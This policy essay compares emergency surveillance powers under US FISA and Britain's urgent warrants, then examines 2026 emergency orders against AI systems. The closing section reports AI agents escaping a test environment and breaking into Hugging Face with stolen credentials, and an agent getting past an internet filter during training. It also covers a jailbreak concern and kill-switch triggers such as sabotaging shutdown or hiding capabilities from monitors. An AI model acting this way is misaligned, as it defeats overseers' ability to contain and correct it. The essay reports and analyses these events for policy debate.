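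The application raised a new legal question because Congress had passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2. The act banned the bulk collection of call data with these devices and required each application to use a "specific selection term", such as a name or number that identifies a particular person or device and so limits what the government collects. Judge James Boasberg had to decide whether two terms in the application met this definition. He concluded that applying it to the unusual facts of the case required a novel interpretation of the law. The government blacked out both terms before releasing his opinion.

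The same act had created a way for the court to hear from someone other than the government. An amicus curiae is an outsider, usually a lawyer, who helps a court with a legal or technical question. If an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, the FISA Court must appoint an amicus from a list of at least five people, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It may also choose someone not on the list.

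Boasberg decided not to appoint anyone. The act was two weeks old and the list was still empty. He could have chosen someone not on the list, but he had received the draft only about two days before the deadline, which left an outsider little time to contribute anything useful. Missing the deadline would have been "tantamount to a denial", because the government would have lost the use of the information.

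He accepted that an important enough case might justify hearing an amicus's argument and reaching a decision within two days. He thought this case did not, because the FBI had stopped using the device and had learned little from it.

The opinion decides only whether to appoint an amicus and does not reveal whether Boasberg approved the application. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [redacted], a U.S. Person*, the outcome has never become public. The opinion also does not discuss whether there had been an emergency on June 11, though Boasberg could have raised that with the government separately.

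Three months later the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did appoint an outsider, Preston Burton, in its *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae* (2015). It used the same discretionary power that Boasberg had declined to use in June. Burton was to address whether, after November 28, the government could keep and use telephone records from its old bulk programme. The court had time to set a briefing schedule, so lack of time was probably a bigger obstacle in June than the empty list.

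In this case the use bar worked as Congress intended, by bringing a finished operation before a judge. Poland's 2016 law required no such review if the agency stopped within three months. The FBI's exigent letters had shown how often officials neglect the paperwork when they can keep the information anyway.

But the deadline also kept the judge from hearing an opposing argument, partly because the government took almost five of the seven days to send him a draft. Congress could have let the court extend the deadline while the government kept the material sealed, with an exception for threats to life. The judge would then not have had to choose between hearing an amicus and letting the government use what it had collected.

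Boasberg's view that the question had little future importance is also debatable. The FBI no longer needed this device, but his reading of a definition that was only two weeks old could guide later applications, which the court would normally also hear in secret.

### Business records and section 702

The USA FREEDOM Act also let the Attorney General demand business records immediately in an emergency, if waiting for a court order was impossible. The Attorney General then had seven days to apply to the court. This clause expired in March 2020 along with the broad records power it belonged to, leaving a narrower, older power in place.

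In 2015, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, described an earlier exception for searches of the NSA's bulk database of telephone records. From February 2014, the FISA Court's orders had required a judge to find reasonable suspicion before the government searched the database, except in a "true emergency".

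Section 702, the 2008 law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad through American companies, has a much broader emergency procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence normally send the court a sworn certification before the surveillance begins, and the court has 30 days to review it.

In an emergency, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence may begin surveillance before submitting the certification to the court, as long as they submit it within seven days. The United States Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* (2023) requires them to determine that "exigent circumstances" exist, meaning that important intelligence might otherwise be lost or arrive too late and that there is no time to get a court order. The court then has 30 days from the submission to rule, so surveillance could run for up to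 37 days before a ruling was due.

The certification must state that the officials have made this determination. The court checks whether a certification contains all the required elements, so it would notice a missing statement, but its list of matters for review does not include whether the circumstances were really exigent. The same is true under the main FISA emergency clause, but an authorization under that clause covers particular targets, while one under section 702 can cover a whole category of foreign intelligence.

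The agencies may rarely need the exigent route. Once a certification exists, the officials can amend it or its procedures at any time, even without an emergency, and use the new version while the court reviews it, provided they submit the change within seven days. There appears to be no public record of the exigent route being used to start a new authorization.

Section 702 also gives the court something it lacked in June 2015, a party with a reason to oppose the government. A communications company that receives an order to help, called a directive, can challenge it:

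1. The company must begin helping immediately, but it may petition the FISA Court to change or cancel the directive.
2. The presiding judge assigns the petition to a judge within 24 hours.
3. That judge has five days for a first review and must reject a petition that has no serious legal argument.
4. If the petition needs a full review, the judge must decide it within 30 days of the assignment.

The directive stays in force unless the judge changes or cancels it. A company's challenge does not delay urgent surveillance, but a judge still hears the company's argument against the surveillance within a fixed time. However, the company might not object to an intrusion that affects only its customers.

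### Emergency searches of Americans' messages

Section 702 forbids officials from targeting Americans, but agencies still collect an American's messages when they write to a foreign target. The FBI can later search the collected material for the American's name, telephone number or email address. Whether these searches need their own approval is a separate question, because the surveillance has already happened.

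The 2023 edition of the United States Code required FBI agents to get a FISA Court order before reading some messages that they had found by searching for an American. The requirement applied only in criminal investigations unrelated to national security, and only when agents had not designed the search to find foreign intelligence. Agents could skip the order if the FBI determined that the messages could help with a threat of death or serious bodily harm. This exception removed the judge's approval instead of postponing it, because the provision did not require the FBI to ask the court afterwards.

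When Congress renewed section 702 in April 2024, it banned searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, except in response to threats to life or to meet legal duties to disclose evidence. It also required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for information about an American in advance. An agent may search without this approval if they reasonably believe the search could help reduce or end a threat to life or of serious bodily harm.

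The person who wants the search therefore decides whether the emergency exception applies. The Justice Department audits the searches later, but no judge has to confirm each emergency. This arrangement is closer to the internal checks on exigent letters than to FISA's emergency clause for wiretaps. However, the 2024 law requires written justifications and records, which exigent letters often lacked.

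The FBI's searches of an intelligence database for information about Americans and others in the United States fell about 90 percent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025).

A FISA Court ruling of March 17, 2026, casts doubt on these counts. The ruling is still secret, but newspapers have described parts of it. Analysts could run a broad search and then filter the results to show only one American's messages. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court considered this a search of that person and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. Agencies had used the filters without the approvals, justifications and records the law requires.

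*Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that the yearly counts and audits left out these searches. The omission also weakens the FBI's claim that about 99 percent of its searches followed the rules, since auditors can only assess the searches they know about. Agents had no need to claim an emergency if they could reach the same messages with a filter.

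The court still approved another year of surveillance. The law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary by September 13, but two senators complained on October 26 that it had not done so. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing.

Ordinary courts can also review searches if the government prosecutes someone. Locke Step recounts one such case in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the collected messages was a separate event from collecting them under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one resident's messages without a warrant, but still let prosecutors use the evidence those searches produced.

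### Renewal and lapse in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. House Republican leaders could not pass a five-year or an 18-month renewal, and Congress extended the law only until April 30 (Michigan Public, 2026).

On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) described the bill's changes as limited. FBI lawyers would have to approve searches for information about Americans, a written justification for each search would go to ODNI, and misuse could be punished by up to five years in prison. The bill did not require a judge to approve these searches in either ordinary or urgent cases.

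The next day Congress passed another short extension, to June 12. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, and on June 11 the House rejected a further extension, 218 to 198. Most Democrats opposed it because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator without known national security experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The law lapsed at the end of June 12.

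Surveillance continued after the lapse because the law allows it until the court's existing approval expires on March 17, 2027. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reports that some communications companies warned they could not bear the legal risk of continuing to help. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expected the court to enforce compliance quickly. She told KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that refusal could cost a company $250,000 a day.

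The early evidence supports her view. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

The lapse covered the whole part of FISA that contains section 702, including its exigent route. It did not affect the emergency clauses for wiretaps, physical searches and pen registers. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) argues that officials could use these older powers for any urgent target. The argument is reasonable for a few people against whom the government has good evidence, but the older powers would not work for the whole programme, which covers hundreds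 of thousands of foreigners a year, because each wiretap needs its own showing of probable cause.

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Congress had not decided by November 18 whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Campaign groups opposed attaching it because they wanted a separate vote on requiring a warrant.

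The warrant proposals differ on when a judge would have to approve. Some would require approval before the FBI searches for an American, and others only before it reads the messages that the search finds. The second version is easier to use in an emergency, because agents who search for a kidnapping suspect's telephone number and find nothing would not need a judge.

Public discussion of the 2026 proposals gave little attention to emergencies. A warrant amendment from April 2024 had an exception for imminent threats to life, so agents would not have had to wait for a judge in those cases. The amendment failed in the House on a 212-212 tie. Officials have objected that warrants would be legally unnecessary and too cumbersome, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

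An emergency exception addresses concerns about delay, but not about workload. The FBI reported 5,518 searches in 2024. The FISA Court issued 1,437 orders based on probable cause in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. A warrant for every search could have required almost four times as many rulings. Requiring one only when agents wanted to read the results would reduce that number, though by how much is unclear.

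### What the public figures leave out

The published figures do not show how often officials have used FISA's emergency clauses since 2008. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report each year how many applications the FISA Court received, granted, modified and denied, and how often the court appointed an amicus or found an appointment inappropriate, as Boasberg did. It does not have to report emergency authorizations separately.

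The government's statistics have a similar gap. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) has chapters on each type of surveillance order but none on emergencies. FISA requires the Attorney General to tell committees of Congress how many emergency authorizations there were and how many the court later approved or denied, but the government classifies these figures. Attorney General Ashcroft gave his total in 2003 at a Senate hearing, not in a regular public series.

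The main figures that remain secret are:

- how many emergency authorizations officials have issued under each FISA power;
- how many ended without an application to the court;
- how often the court refused approval after an emergency authorization;
- how often the Attorney General used information despite a refusal, because of a threat to life.

Without these figures, the debate about the court has focused on applications in general. Critics call it a rubber stamp because the government's reports for 1979 to 2012 list only 11 refusals among almost 34,000 applications. The usual reply is that the court has most of its influence before the government files a final application. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling (see the first section). The Justice Department counts only final applications in its statistics, and it has acknowledged that it may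 change or withdraw a draft before that stage. A draft that the government withdrew after a judge objected would not appear as a refusal.

Two sets of figures support this reply. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. The Administrative Office counts drafts as well as final applications, and its report for 2017 gives a fuller picture:

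| Result in 2017 | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 1,147 | 71.1% |
| Modified | 391 | 24.2% |
| Denied in part | 50 | 3.1% |
| Denied in full | 26 | 1.6% |
| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

The court therefore changed or refused more than a quarter of the applications, which is hard to reconcile with automatic approval, although complete refusals were rare. The figures do not measure how important the changes were. A judge might have shortened one order by a few weeks and prevented serious misuse by changing another.

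The defence is much weaker for emergency authorizations. Revising an ordinary draft can protect someone before the surveillance begins, but after an emergency authorization the judge can only improve the paperwork for surveillance that has already happened. The court also has less time to ask questions. In June 2015 it received the draft about two days before the approval deadline. The court's figures also leave out operations that officials end without applying for approval, and these may be the cases with the weakest evidence.

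A high approval rate is also weak evidence that the judges received accurate facts. In November 2000 the court held a special meeting about the number of inaccurate FBI affidavits (Reagan, 2023, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation*). The problem recurred in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges approved them, and an inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions. He could compare the sworn applications with the FBI's files, which the judges had not seen.

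## British urgent warrants in use, 2015 to 2026

Britain publishes how many of its warrants were urgent, while the American government classifies its count of emergency authorizations under FISA. The British figures come from the yearly reports of the Interception of Communications Commissioner and, for the years since 2017, IPCO's yearly reports.

### Urgent interception since 2015

Britain issued about 80 urgent interception warrants in 2015, 67 in 2016 and 341 in 2017. By 2019 the urgent share of applications had fallen to around 3 percent, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. The share was much higher again in 2024, the latest year covered by IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

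| Year | Interception warrants | Urgent | Urgent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3,059 | About 80 | 2.6% |
| 2016 | 3,007 | 67 | 2.2% |
| 2017 | 3,535 | 341 | 9.6% |
| 2019 | About 3,300 | About 100 (estimated from the share) | About 3% |
| 2024 | 3,058 | 264 | 8.6% |

The official grounds for urgent warrants have included an imminent threat to life and a delivery of drugs expected within 24 hours. For 2024, IPCO attributed urgency to "time-sensitive operational reasons" and gave a threat to life as its example. It published only the total of 264 warrants, so it is unclear how many concerned a danger to someone and how many concerned a brief opportunity to collect evidence or intelligence.

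The number of urgent warrants rose fivefold in 2017. The terrorist attacks in London and Manchester that year may explain part of the rise. Review by judicial commissioners cannot have caused the increase, because they began to review interception warrants only in the second half of 2018, according to IPCO's report for 2019.

IPCO reported that the urgent share of warrants was lower in 2019, the first full year of the double lock, than in previous years. It must have meant 2017 and 2018, because the shares in 2015 and 2016 were lower than in 2019. Agencies had not rushed to use the urgent procedure as the loophole that Amnesty International had feared. Between 2019 and 2024, the urgent share nearly tripled while the total number of warrants fell slightly. This rise is harder to interpret. Agencies may have learned to use the procedure for convenience, but the share was even higher in 2017,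 when even non-urgent warrants did not need a judge's approval.

The definition of an urgent warrant also changed in June 2018, which makes the years hard to compare. Before then, it was a warrant that an official signed for an absent minister. Since then, it has been one that takes effect before a commissioner approves it. If a minister signs a warrant in person and interception starts before a commissioner approves it, the warrant is urgent today but would have been an ordinary one in 2016.

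The totals also include renewals, which agencies must count separately in their yearly return to IPCO, according to a copy of the instructions published by Rotherham Council. Officials know in advance when a warrant will expire, so they should rarely need to renew one urgently. The urgent share of new warrants is therefore probably well above 8.6 percent. For example, if half the warrants in 2024 had been renewals, the 264 urgent ones would have made up about 17 percent of new warrants.

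### Urgent hacking and other surveillance

Urgent warrants are more common for hacking than for interception. Almost one in five hacking warrants in 2024 were urgent (565 of 3,028). The interception and hacking figures may overlap, because intelligence agencies often combine both powers in one warrant. In 2019, at least, IPCO included these combined warrants in its interception total.

IPCO also published figures on urgent authorizations for two kinds of surveillance under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Directed surveillance is covert watching or listening outside homes and private vehicles, such as following a suspect, while intrusive surveillance takes place inside a home or private vehicle. Both sets of figures exclude the intelligence agencies.

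| Power, 2024 | Total | Urgent | Urgent share | Commissioner's role in an urgent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 3,028 | 565 | 18.7% | Reviews necessity and proportionality afterwards |
| Interception | 3,058 | 264 | 8.6% | Reviews necessity and proportionality afterwards |
| Directed surveillance | 5,814 | 499 | 8.6% | None |
| Intrusive surveillance by the police | 203 | 9 | 4.4% | Reviews afterwards and may quash for lack of urgency |

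Unlike interception, directed surveillance does not need a commissioner's approval even in ordinary cases, so an officer who declares a case urgent avoids only some internal procedure. Yet the urgent share was the same as for interception. This suggests that much of the urgency in police work comes from the pace of investigations, although the cases and agencies differ too much for a firm conclusion.

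Intrusive surveillance had the lowest urgent share of the four, and it is the only one for which the law expressly lets a commissioner quash an authorization for lack of urgency. That power may discourage weak claims of urgency. The share may also be low because hiding a microphone in someone's home usually takes planning, which leaves more time to ask a judge. Nine cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

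IPCO did not explain why hacking warrants are so often urgent. One possible reason is that the power covers secretly copying a phone during a search, when police may have the device for only an hour or two. Another is that a police chief can issue the warrant without asking a minister, so the urgent procedure is easier to start.

### What the refusals show

No published refusal clearly involves an urgent warrant. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*, commissioners approved all 4,574 interception warrants they considered that year, so they refused no urgent interception warrants, and they refused four of 5,327 hacking warrants. In 2024 they refused one of 3,059 interception warrants and eight of 3,036 hacking warrants. The tables for both years combine urgent and ordinary warrants.

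The 2024 figures still set an upper limit on how often commissioners refused urgent warrants. If the one refused interception warrant and all eight refused hacking warrants were urgent, commissioners refused about 0.4 percent of urgent interception warrants and 1.4 percent of urgent hacking warrants. They therefore approved at least 98 percent of the urgent warrants they decided, and perhaps all of them.

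The refused interception warrant may have been ordinary rather than urgent, though the evidence is weak. The instructions for the yearly return require agencies to include urgent warrants in their totals even if a commissioner later rejects them, and IPCO's total of 3,058 leaves out the refused warrant. But IPCO may have removed all refusals before publishing.

The table of refusals does not show what happened after each one, including whether a commissioner ordered the agency to destroy material or limited how it could be used. The commissioners' power over the material is the main remedy when an urgent operation ends before the review, but the yearly figures do not show how often they use it.

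### Errors in urgent cases

The clearest published error concerned how the Home Office signed warrants outside office hours, many of which were probably urgent. The Home Office reported the problem in the autumn of 2021, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2021*. The investigation ended in 2022, when IPCO concluded that the Home Office had corrected the problem. IPCO was also satisfied that agencies now signed changes to warrants at the time of authorization, which suggests that some had previously signed them later.

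A late signature matters because an urgent warrant depends on an accurate record of who decided what and when. The commissioner's deadline runs from the day of issue, and a document signed afterwards could misdescribe the minister's decision. In 2019 IPCO found that agencies kept good records of when they asked for a minister's approval, so the later problem seems to have been with signing rather than with record-keeping in general.

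For 2024, IPCO described no error specific to urgent warrants. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors of all kinds, up from 222 the year before, and IPCO found no systemic failure among them. There are reports of late notice to a commissioner under other powers. In 2022, for example, some police forces failed to tell a commissioner about a new undercover officer within the required seven days. The law on urgent interception sets no separate deadline for notice, so if a minister waited two days before telling a commissioner, IPCO could not clearly count the delay as a breach.

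Errors also appear in the reports long after they happen. Many of the errors that the intelligence agencies reported in 2022 came from earlier years, which IPCO attributed to a backlog that had built up during the pandemic. Few reported errors in a year may therefore mean that agencies had little time to look for them.

Call monitoring in prisons shows how officials can cite urgency after the event. In 2021, inspectors visited six prisons in England and Wales and compared the telephone calls that staff had listened to with the authorizations on file. The prisons could not produce an authorization for a significant proportion of the calls. The prison service suggested that the monitoring would have been justified, for example because a case was urgent. IPCO replied that without records it could give no assurance that all the monitoring was necessary and proportionate. The monitoring fell under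 prison rules and did not need a warrant, but the same problem would arise with any urgent power if officials did not have to record their reasons at the time.

Haste also leads to factual mistakes. In one case from 2024, a suicidal person called the emergency number and the call ended before police knew where the caller was. Someone wrote down one digit of the caller's number incorrectly, so police obtained the wrong subscriber's details and sent officers to the home of an unconnected person in another part of the country. They found the mistake, obtained the right details and identified the caller. The delay apparently caused the caller no further harm.

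IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors with communications data that year and decided that none had caused significant harm. A second person might have caught the wrong digit by checking the number against the original call, and IPCO encourages agencies to make such checks. Earlier approval by a judge would not have prevented the error, since the judge would have received the same number.

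### The longer deadline of March 2020

In March 2020, the Coronavirus Act let the government extend the commissioner's deadline for deciding on an urgent warrant from three working days to as many as twelve, and the government used the power that month. If a minister had issued an urgent warrant on Thursday, April 9, 2020, the day before Good Friday, the commissioner would ordinarily have had to decide by the end of Thursday, April 16. With twelve working days, the deadline would have been Wednesday, April 29, twenty days after the warrant was issued.

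The extension was clearly meant to allow for several commissioners falling ill at once. But it put the whole burden of a shortage of judges on the people under surveillance. A narrower rule could have kept the three-working-day deadline and let the head of IPCO extend it in a particular case if no commissioner was available. It is uncertain whether any commissioner needed the extra time.

### Faster approval in advance

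A government can also deal with urgent cases by giving them a faster form of prior authorization. Britain does this for communications data, where IPCO's staff approve most requests instead of judges. The applicant gives each request a priority, and IPCO has a target for answering it:

- Priority 1 is for the most urgent requests, which police and other authorities handle themselves.
- Priority 2 has a target of six working hours.
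- Priority 3 has a target of the end of the next working day.
- Priority 4 has a target of the end of the sixth working day.

A Priority 2 request still needs approval before the police receive the data. The applicant gets an answer sooner, but other applicants may wait longer.

The share of requests marked Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 percent. The increase strained IPCO's resources and delayed routine requests. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, sometimes in breach of the official code. IPCO raised the problem with the authorities and the National Police Chiefs' Council, and by November the share had fallen to 18 percent. IPCO authorized about 1,600 fewer Priority 2 requests in November than in April, even though it authorized more requests overall.

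The improvement did not require a change in the law. IPCO saw the applications and the grades, so it could compare each claim of urgency with the facts and raise the problem with the forces responsible. Commissioners receive the same kind of information about urgent warrants, but IPCO has not published a similar assessment of how many were really urgent.

Even urgent requests can sometimes wait for a judge. Investigators who want communications data to identify a journalist's source need a commissioner's prior approval. In 2024 there were eleven such applications, two of them urgent, and commissioners refused none. In one case, an anonymous caller had told a journalist where an explosive device was. In another, a caller had told a regional newspaper about two devices, and the police asked for an hour of its incoming calls. A commissioner approved both requests, but IPCO did not publish how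 long the decisions took.

This arrangement depends on having enough reviewers. Applications for communications data grew by 31.5 percent between 2020 and the end of 2024, while IPCO's budget for 2025/26 is about 4 percent lower than the year before. IPCO has warned that further cuts could force it to lengthen its response times. If the six-hour target became twelve hours, more requests would be too urgent to wait for IPCO, and the police would have grounds to approve those requests themselves under Priority 1.

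IPCO also has fewer judges. In October 2024 it went from 15 commissioners each working 90 days a year to 13 each working 80, which cut the available days by 23 percent, from 1,350 to 1,040. IPCO's review concluded that the new arrangement would be more efficient and affordable without reducing the service for authorizations. If the service did get worse, the number of urgent warrants should rise from 2025.

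The figures for 2025 would be the first to cover a full year with fewer judges, but in August 2026 the newest report listed in IPCO's *Annual Reports* web index was still the one for 2024, published in December 2025. Past reports have appeared between eleven and seventeen months after the end of the year they cover, so Parliament and the public learn of any increase in urgent warrants long after it begins.

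### Careful applicants or weak review

IPCO regards the small number of refusals as a good sign, and in its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) attributed it to the care that authorities take with applications and the rigour of the commissioners. But the number would also be small if commissioners approved almost everything without close study.

The events before a decision provide better evidence. In 2022 commissioners asked for clarification in 88 cases. Twelve applications were withdrawn or needed no decision, seven of them because of the commissioners' questions. Including the six refusals of all kinds that year, commissioners stopped at least 13 applications. In 2024 they asked for clarification in 93 cases, and most applicants then supplied enough information or revised the application.

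The statistics leave out some of IPCO's influence. Shortly before new rules on large personal datasets took effect in 2024, the intelligence agencies sent IPCO draft applications, and it objected to how they had defined the categories of data. If the agencies corrected the drafts, the statistics would count the final applications as simple approvals.

Even so, the 93 requests for clarification were just over 1 percent of the roughly 7,200 decisions that commissioners could have refused in 2024. IPCO staff returned about 9 percent of the communications data applications they decided, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary. The FISA Court changed or refused more than a quarter of its applications in 2017. Neither comparison is exact, because the American figures include drafts and a minister's department has already checked most British interception warrants.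 But in both cases reviewers asked for changes much more often than the commissioners did.

The evidence that applicants are careful is stronger for interception than for hacking. Every interception warrant needs a minister's decision, and in 2021 IPCO praised the Home Office's quality control and its advice to the minister. Police hacking warrants do not pass through a minister's department, and an IPCO inspection in 2022 found significant inconsistencies in how forces processed them. The refusal rates fit this difference, with eight refusals for hacking in 2024 and one for interception. Hacking warrants are also more often urgent, so the commissioners' review matters most for hacking, where applications have been less reliably prepared.

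The published figures do not show how often officials used urgent warrants when they had time to seek approval first. Commissioners do not have to decide whether a case was urgent, so the approval rate could be high even if many cases were not.

IPCO could test this without new legislation if it published refusals of urgent warrants separately, along with the time between issue and decision. It is already building a new system for handling warrants, which will let commissioners flag a warrant for inspectors. A commissioner who approved a warrant but doubted that it had been urgent could flag it, and inspectors could then check when the agency first knew it would need the warrant.

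## Emergency orders against AI systems in 2026

On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received an urgent order from the US government. The order required the company to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. No judge is known to have reviewed the order, whereas a British urgent warrant reaches a judge within days, even if the judge almost always approves it.

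A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter. Its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that act, Commerce can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one as broad as this.

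The letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) relays reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House feared China could use the model.

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But an independent expert could have tested the central claim within days by giving the same code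 to GPT-5.5.

Neither Anthropic's statement nor the Just Security analysis mentions any independent reviewer. If Commerce did use the Export Control Reform Act, Anthropic would also have had trouble getting independent review, because that act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Constitutional claims would still be possible. By July 23, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described the block as temporary, which suggests that it lasted less than six weeks.

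The order concerned access to finished models, not training. But it covered foreign employees, so a similar order could disrupt a training run by removing some of the people who operate it, without stopping the computation.

### The incidents of July and September

The June dispute was about what customers might do with a released model. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one still in internal testing, had themselves escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

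According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not discover its agents' role until July 20. Even an official with full power to shut the models down could not have used that power in time, because the company did not yet know its models were responsible.

On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI ended the run that month and then announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI took both steps without a government order, and it would also decide when the safeguards were good enough to resume.

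These events moved the debate furthest in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build a "kill switch". On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers in its recitals to agents that had worked to defeat security protocols, sometimes together. The order also sought to add loss of control, such as the Hugging Face attack, to the incidents that companies must report, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Existing state law required reports only of incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophe.

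### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on July 23. They had evidently drafted it for reasons other than the Hugging Face attack, because the published text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. News accounts nevertheless treated the attack as the reason for the bill. The sponsors cited both the attack and the June export order when they announced it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

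The bill would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The developer would carry out the order itself, so officials would not need direct access to its computers.

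The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognizes four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
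- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's faults.

The fourth kind is very broad. AI systems often do something other than what their developers wanted, and the bill does not require this to cause any harm. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), but they do not limit the definition. A customer-service system that kept offering unauthorized refunds could arguably qualify. The requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident would then be the main protection against an excessive response.

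But the trigger is narrow in that an incident must already have happened. Strong evidence that a model is about to help someone release a pathogen would not be enough if the model had not yet sabotaged or concealed anything, or done anything else on the list. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in the part on technical capabilities, which does not empower the Secretary to issue orders.

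The bill also does not require urgency. The Secretary could issue an order months after an incident, without finding that waiting for a judge would defeat the order's purpose. Unlike in surveillance law, no judge would approve an order in advance, even if there were time.

An order could require the company to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Under the bill, the Secretary would also consider requiring companies to be capable of milder steps, such as reducing a system's computing power, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency described a sequence in which officials might try these steps before a shutdown. The bill requires the measure to be proportionate but does not require officials to try milder steps first.

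After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records. This makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse and keeps evidence for a later review. The company must also notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the department must then verify compliance. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

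### Petitions, penalties and the court

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the bill treats silence as a refusal. Separately, the company has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review it.

Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the company uses all the time it has.

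| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| Company petitions the Secretary | Wednesday, March 3, noon |
| Secretary decides, or silence counts as refusal | Monday, March 8 |
| Company asks the D.C. Circuit for review | Friday, April 30 |
| Court decides | No deadline |

An emergency wiretap that began at the same time would end on March 8 unless the FISA Court had approved it. But under the Kill Switch Act, the shutdown stays in force if the Secretary says nothing. The bill does not set an expiration date for orders or require that they be renewed.

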